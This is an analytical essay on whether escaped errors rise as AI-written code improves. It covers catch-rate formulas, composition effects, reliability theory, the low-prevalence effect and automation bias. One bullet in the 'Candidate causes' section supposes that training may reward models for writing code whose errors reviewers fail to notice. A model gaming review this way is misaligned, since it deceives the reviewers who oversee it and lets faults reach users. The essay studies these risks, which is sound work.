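# Do reviewers' catch rates fall faster than error rates as AI-written code improves?

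## What is being compared, and when escaped errors rise

In code review, someone reads a proposed change to a program before the change is added. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, trace the practice to formal inspections with assigned roles and meetings. In the looser modern form, one or a few colleagues look at the change when they have time and comment on the lines that bother them. Review has other uses, such as spreading knowledge of the code through a team, but it is best known as a way to find errors.

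AI models write a growing share of the code that reviewers read. Google's chief executive said AI generates 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Much of this code comes from agents, models that can run programs and edit files as well as write text. On the code-hosting site GitHub, agents drafted more than 40% of the pull requests (proposed sets of code changes submitted for review) opened in September 2026, according to GitHub's own figures in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).

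AI-written code takes much the same route from model to use everywhere. According to Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com*, GitHub's Copilot agent takes a task from a written request, edits the code in a temporary workspace, where it can run the automated tests, and opens a pull request. A reviewer then accepts the change or asks for corrections, which the agent makes. If a project requires a set number of approvals, approval from the person working with the agent does not count, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, and somebody else has to approve the change.

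The reviewer may be a person, an AI, or both. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders sponsored by a vendor of AI review tools. Of those surveyed, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, and 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review code those same agents wrote.

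A better model makes fewer errors, but those that remain may be harder to spot, and reviewers may check less carefully as their trust grows. *Habituation at the Gate*, a 2026 study of repeat reviewers, found that approval rates for agents' pull requests rose with the reviewers' experience. If review weakens enough, more errors could reach users even though the model makes fewer.

### The terms and the formula

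The error rate, p, is the share of changes that contain an error when they reach review. Bugs that an agent fixes before then, such as after a failed test, don't count, because no reviewer had the chance to catch them. So p can fall because the model writes better code, or because the agent tests more before it hands the code over. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined transcripts of Claude at work on a codebase written entirely by AI, and counted four errors in the code and eight in the tests, together about 11% of the times the model generated code. Project histories would not show any errors that the agent fixed before saving its work.

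The catch rate, c, is the share of those errors that review finds before anyone accepts the change. The miss rate is the remainder, 1 − c, and an error that gets past review into the accepted code is an escaped error. With N changes, and at most one error in each:

escaped errors = N × p × (1 − c)

Jones (2011), in *Software Defect Removal Efficiency*, already applied the same subtraction to everything a software company does to remove defects before delivery, including testing. His averages for coding were 1.75 defects per function point (a unit of software size) and 95% removed, which leaves about 0.09 per function point in the delivered software. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applies the formula to people checking AI drafts, also assuming at most one defect per draft. If changes can contain several errors, p becomes the average number per change and the rest of the argument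 still holds. Differences in size are a bigger problem, because a longer pull request has more room for mistakes. Comparing p between two models is therefore fair only if their changes are similar in size, and 67% of the respondents in Kerner's article said their pull requests had grown.

The catch rate also has to include errors in changes that nobody reads. In open-source repositories for AI research, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that a human other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI. The share was a median of 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces. If reviewers find half the errors in whatever they read, c is 0.40 when they read 80% of changes and 0.36 when they read 72%, even though their skill is the same.

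Nobody can observe c directly, because nobody can count undiscovered errors. Course slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology give the standard estimate, which is the number of errors found in review divided by the number found in review or later. This omits errors that never surface, so the estimate is too high. The overestimate will be largest when the escaped errors are subtle, and those are the errors of concern here. The calculation also requires tracking escaped defects, which only 22% of the survey's respondents said their organisations do.

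One more simplification hides in the formula: it treats a caught error as a repaired one, and it ignores false alarms, a reviewer's reports of errors where there are none. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, a company's study of its own AI business analyst, adds a fix rate r (the share of caught errors that get repaired), a false-alarm rate f and a breakage rate b (the share of false alarms that lead someone to damage correct work). In the present notation, the errors left after review are

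N × [p × (1 − c × r) + (1 − p) × f × b]

On spreadsheet tasks, the company's automatic checker caught about 20% of errors and about 75% of repairs succeeded, so checking removed about 15% of the errors. No false alarm did any damage in that test. When false alarms do cause damage, they matter more as the model improves, because more of the work they can spoil is correct. The simpler formula is good enough for what follows.

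### Same percentages, opposite results

Suppose two teams each have 1,000 changes to review. Both switch to a better model, and their error rate halves from 20% to 10%. Both teams' catch rates fall by 80%. The teams differ only in their starting catch rates, which were 60% for the careful team and 40% for the hurried team.

| | Careful team, old model | Careful team, new model | Hurried team, old model | Hurried team, new model |
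|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors reaching review | 200 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 12% | 40% | 8% |
| Errors caught | 120 | 12 | 80 | 8 |
| Errors escaped | 80 | 88 | 120 | 92 |

The catch rate falls faster than the error rate in both teams, by 80% against 50%, yet escaped errors rise in the careful team and fall in the hurried one. The usual wording can also mislead when the catch rate falls more slowly than the error rate. If a third team's reviewers go from catching 85% of errors to catching 65% while the error rate halves as before, the catch rate falls by only about 24%, but escaped errors still rise from 30 to 35.

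What reaches users depends on the miss rate, and a percentage fall in the catch rate is a poor guide to it. Write p₀ and c₀ for the old model, p₁ and c₁ for the new one. With the number of changes fixed, escapes rise when p₁(1 − c₁) is larger than p₀(1 − c₀), or, after rearranging, when

(1 − c₁) / (1 − c₀) > p₀ / p₁

Escaped errors rise when the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. Here the error rate halved. The careful team's miss rate went from 40% to 88%, a factor of 2.2, so more errors escaped. The hurried team's went from 60% to 92%, a factor of about 1.5, so fewer did.

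### How bad it can get

A miss rate cannot exceed 100%, so the left side of the condition cannot exceed 1 / (1 − c₀), which depends only on the reviewers' initial catch rate. Reviewers who initially catch 50% of errors can at most double their miss rate. If the error rate halves over the same period, even reviewers who no longer catch anything would let through the same number of errors per change as before.

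Jones reports that informal peer review finds 35% to 60% of defects, with an average of 50%. That puts the ceiling between about 1.5 and 2.5. These are one consultant's 2011 figures for human-written software, so they are only a plausible starting value. Formal code inspections averaged 85% in the same data, for a ceiling of 6.7. Escaped errors can rise most where reviewers start with the highest catch rates. A fall from 85% to 70% doubles the share of errors that escape, from 15% to 30%, which is enough to cancel a halving of the error rate.

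Escapes per change can never exceed the error rate. The hurried team used to let through 12 errors per 100 changes, and its new model makes only 10, so even with no review it could not have let through more per change than before. The careful team used to let through 8, so its escapes could rise. Such a rise cannot last if models keep improving, because once the error rate drops below the old escape rate, the team would do better with the new model and no review than it did with the old model and its best reviewers.

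Manufacturers have long known that reducing the defects entering inspection can increase the defects that escape it. *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, from a handbook by the US standards institute NIST, gives an example in which an inspector draws 52 items from a lot of 10,000. The lot passes if at most three of them are defective; otherwise the inspector checks the entire lot and replaces every defective item. When 12% of incoming items are defective, few lots pass on their samples, and only 1.38% of outgoing items are defective. When 6% of incoming items are defective, the outgoing figure rises to 3.72%, because the chance that a lot passes on its sample rises from 11.5% to 62%. At 2% incoming, the outgoing figure falls to 1.96%. The inspector is equally competent at all three rates, and the rule is a sensible one. Code reviewers do not work by lots, so the example shows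 that the effect is possible but is not evidence about code review.

Lijo derives a case in which the share of drafts with escaped errors stays constant as drafts improve. A checker who knows the error rate, and who weighs time spent checking against the harm of a missed defect, will check less as drafts improve. If the chance of still not having found a defect decays exponentially with checking time, the reduced checking exactly offsets the improvement. With the weights from one of Lijo's examples, about 0.85% of drafts go out with a defect whether the model errs in 10% of drafts or 5%, so the miss rate doubles from 8.5% to 17%. Once the error rate drops below 0.85%, checking is no longer worth the time, and escaped errors fall along with the error rate. The exact offset depends on the exponential decay and on the checker being right about the error rate.

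### More changes to review

So far N has stayed at 1,000. But AI also makes changes easier to produce, and half of the respondents in Kerner's article said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25%. If the hurried team's volume grows by 30%, it has 1,300 changes, 130 errors and a miss rate of 92%. Then 119.6 errors escape, about as many as the 120 that escaped before the new model arrived.

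For totals, then, the condition needs another factor:

(N₁ / N₀) × (1 − c₁) / (1 − c₀) > p₀ / p₁

Volume has no ceiling, so the previous argument does not rule out a rise in total escapes. The hurried team's miss rate could grow by a factor of at most 1.67, but multiplying that by 1.3 for the growth in volume gives 2.17, which is more than 2.

N is also not independent of c. Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that agents write far faster than people can read, and that human reading speed has not changed. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes the same point in theoretical terms, arguing that agents' output grows with computing power while oversight depends on human time. More changes per reviewer can mean less attention for each. In that case, growth in volume raises the number of escaped errors both by adding changes that may contain errors and by lowering the share of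 errors that reviewers catch.

### Four quantities that people confuse

"More bugs are getting through" can mean at least four things, and they can move in different directions at the same time.

Escapes per change, p × (1 − c), is the figure to use for comparing two models or two ways of reviewing. For the careful team, it rises from 8% to 8.8%. Some industry measures have similar names but measure something else. The "escape ratio" in PSM's *Continuous Iterative Development*, a guide to software measurement, divides escaped defects by all defects, so applied to review alone it is the miss rate. For the hurried team, that ratio rises from 60% to 92% even though escapes per change fall by almost a quarter.

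Total escapes, N × p × (1 − c), are closer to what users and maintainers have to deal with. If a company doubles its output and the rate of escapes per change stays constant, it has twice as many new faults to deal with.

The chance that an accepted change is faulty depends on what happens after a reviewer catches an error. If the agent corrects the error, the team accepts all 1,000 changes and the chance equals escapes per change. If reviewers discard faulty changes instead, the team accepts fewer than 1,000. With the old model, the careful team discards 120 changes and accepts 880, of which 80 (9.1%) are faulty. With the new model, it discards 12 and accepts 988, of which 88 (8.9%) are faulty. More errors escape with the new model, but each accepted change is slightly less likely to be faulty.

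Harm is the hardest to measure, because it requires an estimate of how much damage each error does. Osmani uses the engineers' term "blast radius" for what happens when a piece of code breaks, which can be nothing or can involve customers' money. Lijo measures the harm from an escaped defect in minutes of later work, 600 of them in the example above. The hurried team's escaped errors fell from 120 to 92 at constant volume, but if the average one now does over 30% more harm than before, total harm has grown.

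The evidence on the severity of escaped bugs is mixed. Yang and colleagues and *CR-Bench* (2026) both found that AI reviewers miss minor bugs more often than serious ones, so counting the bugs they miss will overstate the harm. But *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?* (2026) found that in C and C++ programs, bugs that got past testing took longer to fix and needed more complex changes than those developers caught before release. Repair effort is only one part of harm, though, and a bug that is tedious to fix may never have harmed a user.

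## Why a better model can leave harder errors behind

A single catch rate averages over errors that reviewers spot at a glance and errors they almost never spot. PentesterLab's *How AI-Generated Code Is Changing Secure Code Review* (2025) predicts that AI will make simple, well-documented vulnerabilities rarer, while subtle logic flaws are "here to stay" and may become more common. PentesterLab sells code review training and offers no data for the prediction, but there are reasons to take it seriously.

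Models learn to avoid some errors more easily than others. According to *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025), syntax errors are among the easier ones, because syntax follows rules that recur throughout the training code. Logic errors can come from misunderstanding what the code is for, and can occur even when the syntax is perfect. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025), a study of Java programs, found that between 9% and 19% of the bugs, depending on the model, broke the rules for calling other code. Avoiding these bugs takes a lot of analysis of how an error would spread through several branches of the program, and a reviewer has to do much the same analysis to find them.

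The same reviewer's catch rates can differ just as much from one kind of bug to another. Zietsman (2026) planted one bug in each of several short Python functions and had Claude review each function five times. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a wrong rule for leap years, in every run. It never found the bug in a function that estimates interest rates between two known points. The function interpolated linearly, but the bond market's convention is logarithmic, and nothing in the code indicated that. The tests were small, and the bugs were chosen to make a point.

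### Easy errors and hard errors

Suppose that errors come in several types. Write pᵢ for the number of errors of type i per change, and cᵢ for the share of them that review catches. Then

escapes per change = Σ pᵢ × (1 − cᵢ)

and the overall catch rate is an average of the separate catch rates, in which common types count for more:

c = Σ pᵢcᵢ / Σ pᵢ

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues built a model of this kind in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (2000), long before AI wrote code. In it, each possible fault has its own probability of being in the program and of getting past a given check. They prove that the expected number of faults left after the check is the expected number before it, multiplied by the average chance that the check misses a fault, with each fault weighted by its probability of being in the program.

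Suppose there are two types of error, easy and hard, and reviewers catch 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. The old model makes 80 easy errors and 20 hard ones per 1,000 changes. The new model makes 90% fewer easy errors but only 20% fewer hard ones.

| Per 1,000 changes | Old model: errors made | Old model: escaped | New model: errors made | New model: escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
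| Easy errors | 80 | 8 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Hard errors | 20 | 16 | 16 | 12.8 |
| All errors | 100 | 24 | 24 | 13.6 |
| Overall catch rate | 76% | | 43% | |

The catch rate has fallen from 76% to 43%, although no reviewer got worse. Reviewers still catch 90% of easy errors and 20% of hard ones, but most of the errors they see are now hard. The overall rate fell only because the mix of errors changed, which is called a composition effect. The number of errors that escape review has also fallen, by 43%.

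The share of escaped errors that are hard also rises, from two thirds under the old model to 94% under the new one. A maintainer who deals with escaped bugs all day would be right to say that they have become subtler, but there are also fewer of them. Reports that AI's bugs are getting harder to spot are therefore not evidence that more of them are getting through.

A shift toward harder errors can lower the catch rate only to a certain point. If the new model made no easy errors, reviewers would still catch 20% of the hard ones. A catch rate below 20% would mean something else had changed.

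### What has to happen for escapes to rise

Escapes per change cannot rise if no type of error becomes more common or harder to catch, so the fall in escapes in this example does not depend on the numbers chosen.

The miss rate for type i is mᵢ = 1 − cᵢ, and escapes per change are the sum of the products pᵢ × mᵢ over all types. Since neither factor can be negative, a product cannot grow unless at least one of its factors does. So if no pᵢ or mᵢ grows, escapes per change cannot grow either.

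Escapes per change can therefore rise only if at least one type of error becomes more common or harder to catch. Even then, a fall in other types may make up for it. In the example, suppose that easy errors fall from 80 to 8 as before, but hard errors rise from 20 to 30. Then 0.8 easy errors and 24 hard ones escape, for a total of 24.8, slightly above the old 24. The new model makes 62% fewer errors, but more of them escape in total. Hard errors have to increase by more than 45% to raise the total, because the drop in easy errors prevents 7.2 escapes.

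Falling catch rates cannot push the number of escaped errors above its old level with the new model in the table. That model makes 24 errors per 1,000 changes, the same number that used to escape, so escapes would return to their old level only if reviewers caught nothing. Escapes can exceed that level when the improvement is smaller. Suppose the new model makes 40 easy errors and 18 hard ones per 1,000 changes, while the catch rates drop to 70% for easy errors and 10% for hard ones. Then 12 easy errors and 16.2 hard ones escape, for a total of 28.2, compared with 24 before.

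To see how much each kind of change contributes, one can split the difference in escapes into two parts, marking the new values with a prime:

change in escapes = Σ (pᵢ′ − pᵢ) × mᵢ + Σ pᵢ′ × (mᵢ′ − mᵢ)

The left-hand sum is the effect the change in errors would have had on escapes if reviewers had stayed as good as before. The right-hand sum is the effect of the change in reviewing. In the last example these are −5.6 and +9.8, so the better model reduced escapes by 5.6 per 1,000 code changes and weaker reviewing added 9.8.

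When this is applied to real data, the result depends on how errors are divided into types. If a type includes errors of unequal difficulty, its catch rate can fall just because the mix of errors changes, and it will look as if reviewers got worse. Littlewood and colleagues report an experiment in which people checked railway signalling programs that contained planted faults. The faults were sorted into two classes, according to whether the code involved one particular way of labelling train routes. Among faults in code that did not involve it, the share of people who missed a given fault ranged from 0% to 78%. Public catalogues of weaknesses group errors by what is wrong with the code, so there is little reason to expect errors in one category to be equally easy to see.

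### Candidate causes

Several changes that might come with a better model could make some type of error more common or harder to catch.

- People give better models harder work. Suppose hard errors occur in 1% of routine changes and 11% of difficult ones, and a team has 900 routine changes and 100 difficult ones, which gives the 20 hard errors of the example. A new model cuts both rates by a fifth, to 0.8% and 8.8%. If the team responds by raising the number of difficult changes to 275 out of 1,000, it gets 30 hard errors. The model improved at both kinds of work, and hard errors still rose by half.
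- New models can have new weaknesses. A new model is not the old one with some of its errors deleted, and a change in training that removes one bad habit may create another. Reviewers who have learned what to look for in the old model's code may also be slow to notice the new habit.
- Changes can become larger. This raises pᵢ for every type, and it also gives reviewers more to read, which can lower cᵢ.
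- Reviewers may become less vigilant as they see fewer errors, which would lower the catch rate even for types they know well. PentesterLab adds that developers who only skim code they did not write know the program less well, and so may miss deeper problems in it.
- Training may reward what reviewers approve. A model can win approval by writing correct code, but also by writing code whose errors the reviewer doesn't notice. If training favours the latter, the remaining errors become harder to see for a reason that has nothing to do with the difficulty of the task.

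Harder tasks, new weaknesses and larger changes could all raise escapes even if reviewers stayed equally able and attentive. The last two causes, lower vigilance and training for approval, depend on how people and models respond to each other, and counting errors in generated code will not reveal them.

### What survives testing

The idea that checking removes the easy errors first comes from the theory of software reliability, which studies how programs improve as people find and repair their faults. Some faults make a program fail often and others rarely. Those that cause frequent failures tend to be found and repaired sooner, so early repairs do more good than later ones. Littlewood (1981), in *Stochastic Reliability-Growth*, made this argument against early models, which assumed that all faults contribute equally to a program's failures and that each repair therefore helps as much as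 the last. *Littlewood's model in software reliability* (1995) calls the way he assigned failure rates to faults rather ad hoc, but the order of discovery does not depend on the exact rates.

Faults differ enormously in how often they cause failures. The classic source is a 1984 study by Adams, who examined the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems. According to *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics* (1999), Adams observed that a small proportion of the faults in a system causes most of its failures. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running.

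Testers therefore face diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose testers repaired faults as they went along. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time increased almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure increased less than fourfold.

Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, derive a general law for this. They consider a large program that goes through t random tests and is successfully repaired after every failure. If a bug makes a fraction ε of tests fail, its chance of surviving all t tests is about e^(−εt). The failure rate of a program with one or a few bugs should therefore drop exponentially, but Adams had found that in large systems it drops much more slowly, in proportion to 1/t.

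This happens because a large program has bugs with a wide range of ε. After 1,000 tests, a bug that affects one test in ten is almost certainly gone, while one that affects one test in a million almost certainly remains but rarely causes a failure. Bugs that affect about one test in 1,000 contribute most to the failure rate, because they cause failures fairly often and each has a 37% chance of having survived. After 10,000 tests, bugs that affect about one test in 10,000 contribute most, and so on. Adding up the contributions of all the bugs gives a failure rate of about k/t after t tests, where k is a constant smaller than the original number of bugs.

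Brady and colleagues also prove that testing removes the smallest number of bugs consistent with the tests the program has passed, which they call a version of Murphy's law. The remaining bugs may cause failures when someone uses the program differently. They report that, in their own experience of software development, a debugging team soon reaches diminishing returns, and another tester who takes over often finds a number of important bugs quite quickly.

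A model's training may resemble a long series of tests. Training on whether code passes tests will correct the habits that often make tests fail before those that seldom do, so the remaining errors would be ones that such tests rarely reveal. This is a reasonable argument for expecting an unequal improvement like the one in the table, but reliability theory does not prove it, since none of these works is about a program that writes programs.

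Reliability theory also gives a reason to be careful with counts of errors found. *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics* describes a study of two releases of a major commercial system, in which almost all the faults that testers found before release were in modules that later showed almost no faults in use. A high fault count was more likely a sign of thorough testing than of bad code. If reviewers report fewer errors after a switch to a better model, the code may have improved, or the reviewers may be finding a smaller share of its errors.

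### Where the analogy to review fails

A test finds a fault only when the fault makes the program fail, so the faults that survive long testing seldom cause failures under the test conditions. Each of them does little harm unless the program's use changes. Errors that survive review can still cause frequent failures, because whether a reviewer notices an error has little to do with how often it makes the program fail. For example, Zietsman's interest-rate function gives the wrong answer for almost any point between the two known ones, but Claude missed the error in all five reviews.

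The theory also assumes a fixed set of faults, which repairs can only reduce. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this is unrealistic even for ordinary debugging, because a bad repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that could make the program. A new model writes new code. Brady and colleagues also assume that each bug's chance of making a test fail stays the same. Automated tests can satisfy that condition, but a reviewer may pay less attention in the afternoon than in the morning. In effect, the theory assumes that no type of error becomes more common or harder to catch, which rules out both ways escapes per change can rise.

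The model by Littlewood and colleagues comes closer to review because it covers two checks in a row, each with its own strengths. For example, the new model's 8 easy errors and 16 hard ones in the table are exactly what a reviewer would have missed among the old model's 80 and 20. The new model could therefore be the old one with a self-review added before it hands over the code, provided that review is as good as the human one. The human reviewer, now doing a second review, misses 57% of the remaining errors, so 13.6 escape. If the two reviews were independent, the human would again miss 24%, and only 5.8 would escape.

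Littlewood and colleagues prove that this holds in general. A second check of the same kind misses at least as large a share of the faults left by the first as the first missed of the original faults. The two shares are equal only if all faults are equally hard to find. When the two checks are of different kinds, the second does worse on the faults the first left behind if both tend to miss the same faults, and better if each is strong where the other is weak.

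Their data from the railway experiment contain an example of both. The experimenters trained computer science students either to read code or to test it, and gave them two programs with eight planted faults each. After exclusions, 27 readers and 36 testers remained. A reader missed 43% of the faults on average. The published averages imply that a second reader would miss 57% of the faults that a first reader had missed, but only 39% of those that a tester had missed. The faults that testers missed were, if anything, slightly easier than average for readers to find. This result came mostly from one of the two programs, and sixteen faults are too few for a firm conclusion. But agents now routinely run tests before they submit code, and the experiment suggests that the errors those tests miss are not necessarily hard for a human reader to find.

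When an AI reviewer checks code from a closely related model, the two are more likely to miss the same errors. Zietsman argues that the two models learned from similar data and so tend to have the same gaps in their knowledge. In that case, the errors left in the code would disproportionately be ones the reviewer cannot detect.

### If the code also becomes clearer

The most serious objection to the worry about harder errors is that a better model may also make errors easier to find. It may write simpler code, more thorough tests and more accurate explanations, all of which help a reviewer. Even a small effect could reverse the rise in escapes from 24 to 24.8 in the example with 30 hard errors. If clearer code raised the catch rate for hard errors from 20% to 23%, escapes would end up slightly below 24. At a catch rate of 40%, they would fall to 18.8.

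Zietsman discovered the value of clear descriptions by accident. In an early run of one experiment, the functions had docstrings, short descriptions at the top of the code, that gave the conventions the planted bugs violated. The reviewer could find a bug by comparing the code with its description, without knowing anything about insurance or bonds. Zietsman replaced the docstrings with neutral ones because the experiment was meant to test review without a specification. In another experiment, an unused line left in one function was a clue to the bug. Amazon's Q found the bug in all five runs with that line and in two of five without it.

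In one historical case, a better way of writing software left fewer and simpler errors. *Cleanroom Software Engineering for Zero-Defect Software* (Linger, 1993) describes an IBM method in which programmers specified each part of a program formally and checked its correctness by reasoning before anyone ran it. About 17 projects that used the method averaged 3.3 errors per 1,000 lines in all their testing, while conventional software typically had 30 to 50 on entering its first tests. According to Linger, the remaining errors tended to be simple mistakes that testing found easily. In one prototype for air traffic control, only two of 63 errors were severe and only five required a design change.

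Linger worked at the IBM centre that promoted the method, and testing rather than reading found these errors. Still, the case shows that an improvement doesn't have to remove the easy errors first. Cleanroom teams put most of their effort into specification and design, so they removed many of the deep errors and left slips behind. Whether better models improve in the same way depends on which errors their training corrects.

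The errors that models make are also not always hard to find. *Broken by Default*, a 2026 study, used a theorem prover to confirm vulnerabilities in AI-written code. It reports that when its researchers gave 89 of these vulnerable pieces of code back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review, the models recognised 70 as vulnerable. So the models were often able to find an error on review that they had not avoided while writing. Since all 89 pieces were vulnerable, the test does not show how often the models would have raised false alarms about sound code.

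But a clear explanation helps only if it is right. If a model has learned the correct convention but makes a slip in the code, its description and its code will disagree, and a reviewer can notice. If it has learned the wrong convention, the description will probably contain the same mistake as the code, and the tests may too. One of Zietsman's functions swapped the minimum fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft. Claude missed the swap in all five reviews and stated each time that the swapped values were the correct international rules, while Google's Gemini caught the error every time. If Claude had written that function, it would presumably have explained it just as confidently. Clearer explanations should therefore help reviewers catch slips much more than misunderstandings.

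## Experiments on rare targets and trusted automation

People can also start to miss errors simply because errors have become rare. Psychologists first studied this in vigilance experiments, in which participants watched for brief signals. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in later experiments on visual search, the picture stays in view until the participant moves on. Code review is more like these later experiments.

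Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published the best-known of these experiments in 2005. Their participants searched for targets in pictures somewhat like airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff got similar results in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), in which participants looked for a tool in displays of objects. They missed 10% of the tools when half the displays contained one, 19% when a tenth did and 31% when 2% did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence means the share of cases that contain a target.

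Wolfe and colleagues' explanation was that people end their searches sooner and sooner as they keep correctly answering "no target". In Fleck and Mitroff's data, the answers leading up to a miss were on average 231 milliseconds faster than those leading up to a detection.

These are large increases in the miss rate, but prevalence fell by a much larger factor. In the 2005 experiment, prevalence fell by a factor of 50 and the miss rate grew by a factor of about 4.3, so missed targets fell from 35 per 1,000 pictures to 3. If the miss rate grew by the same factor each time prevalence halved, that factor was about 1.3 in both experiments, which is too small to outweigh a halving of the error rate. For missed errors to increase as code improves, something else, such as larger changes or harder errors, would have to raise the miss rate by another factor of more than 1.5 each time the error rate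 halved.

### Sensitivity and the criterion

Signal detection theory splits a person's performance at a yes-or-no task into two parts. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the person can tell cases with a target from cases without one. The criterion is how strong the evidence has to be before the person reports a target.

Suppose a reviewer feels some degree of suspicion about every code change. Suspicion follows a bell curve centred on 0 for sound changes and on 2 for faulty ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the centres, called d′, is 2. If the reviewer objects whenever suspicion exceeds 1, a threshold called the criterion, they catch 84% of faulty changes and wrongly object to 16% of sound ones. If they raise the criterion to 2, they catch 50% of faulty changes and wrongly object to 2% of sound ones. Because d′ hasn't changed, the reviewer can still tell faulty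 changes from sound ones as well as before, but is more reluctant to object.

Rarity is a good reason to be more reluctant, because a suspicious-looking change is then more likely to be a sound one. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the criterion that leads to the fewest mistakes is

criterion = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

where p is the error rate. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2, this gives:

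| Error rate | Best criterion | Catch rate | Sound changes wrongly objected to | Escaped errors per 1,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 16% | 79 |
| 20% | 1.7 | 62% | 5% | 76 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 46% | 2% | 54 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 32% | 0.7% | 34 |

The catch rate drops by more than half even though the reviewer makes the best possible decisions throughout. The number of escaped bugs hardly changes at first and then falls. For a less perceptive reviewer, with a d′ of 1, it would rise from 154 to 191 as the error rate fell from 50% to 30%, and would fall only at lower error rates. An escaped bug usually does more harm than a needless objection, so a sensible reviewer would set a lower criterion than the one used here.

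Real people do seem to shift their criterion when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made people much more reluctant to report a target, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but had no reliable effect on their sensitivity. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which suggests publication bias, so the true shift may be smaller. Most of the studies made targets very rare, typically 2% to 5% of cases, and few tested rates above 10%, so there is little evidence about a fall from 20% to 10%.

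The shift was larger when participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. With rare targets, such feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Code reviewers seldom get immediate feedback on an approval, so the shift is probably smaller for them than in the experiments that gave it. In some sorting tasks without feedback, the shift reverses, and people start to put borderline cases in the category that has become rare.

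A leading account of why people miss rare targets adds a second threshold, which sets how long they search before giving up. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses to drifting attention instead.

### Radiologists and other searchers

Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the effect mattered much outside the laboratory. They gave ten of their twenty participants a key for reversing their previous answer. After corrections, this group missed 4%, 10% and 10% of the tools at the three prevalences, and the differences were no longer statistically significant. Many of the extra misses had been slips, in which people noticed the tool just after pressing the wrong key. If such slips explained the whole effect, it would matter little for code reviewers, who can reread a change before approving it. Fleck and Mitroff expected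 it to matter little for radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and cited a 2003 study that found no significant effect of prevalence on their accuracy.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe then tested radiologists at work in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening, slowly enough that only about 1% of cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a single session and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed during normal screening.

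The radiologists knew that the later session was a study, so the two conditions differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the result, because the radiologists had more reason to be careful when they believed the patients were real. The experiment is good evidence that experts can miss rare targets even when they have time to look, and the slips that Fleck and Mitroff found are unlikely to explain all of the effect. The effect also persisted in face-matching experiments when people could correct their answers or look again.

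One type of target can also be rare while others are common. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs examined millions of trials from a game in which players searched luggage for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items whose type appeared in more than 1% of trials, but only 27% of those whose type appeared in less than 0.15%. Mitroff attributes this to searchers giving less priority to items that seldom appear. A reviewer might likewise stop looking for one kind of bug that a new model rarely produces, while still looking carefully for others. The miss rate was about nine times as high for the rarest items, but the frequency ranges are too broad to show whether the miss rate rose faster than item frequency fell.

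### Trust in a machine

Unlike a baggage screener, who knows little about who packed the bag, a code reviewer often knows which model wrote the change and how well it has done before. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on people who supervise machines or take advice from them. In this literature, complacency means monitoring a machine less well because it usually works.

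In a classic 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system watched for malfunctions, and they had to step in when it overlooked one. After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures than those whose system switched between high and low reliability every ten minutes. When monitoring was the only task, people detected the failures very well with either kind of system. If this carries over to code, reviewers would be more alert when a model's quality visibly varies than when it stays constant.

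According to Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention, affects experts as well as novices, and does not go away with simple practice. A developer who writes code while several agents submit pull requests has their attention divided in much the same way. In *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026) want reviewers to become supervisors of agents and list automation bias among the unsolved problems.

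Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not report it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice. A developer who approves a change because an AI reviewer found nothing wrong may be making an error of omission, and one who "repairs" correct code after a false alarm is making an error of commission. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, so reminding reviewers that the model makes mistakes is unlikely to be enough.

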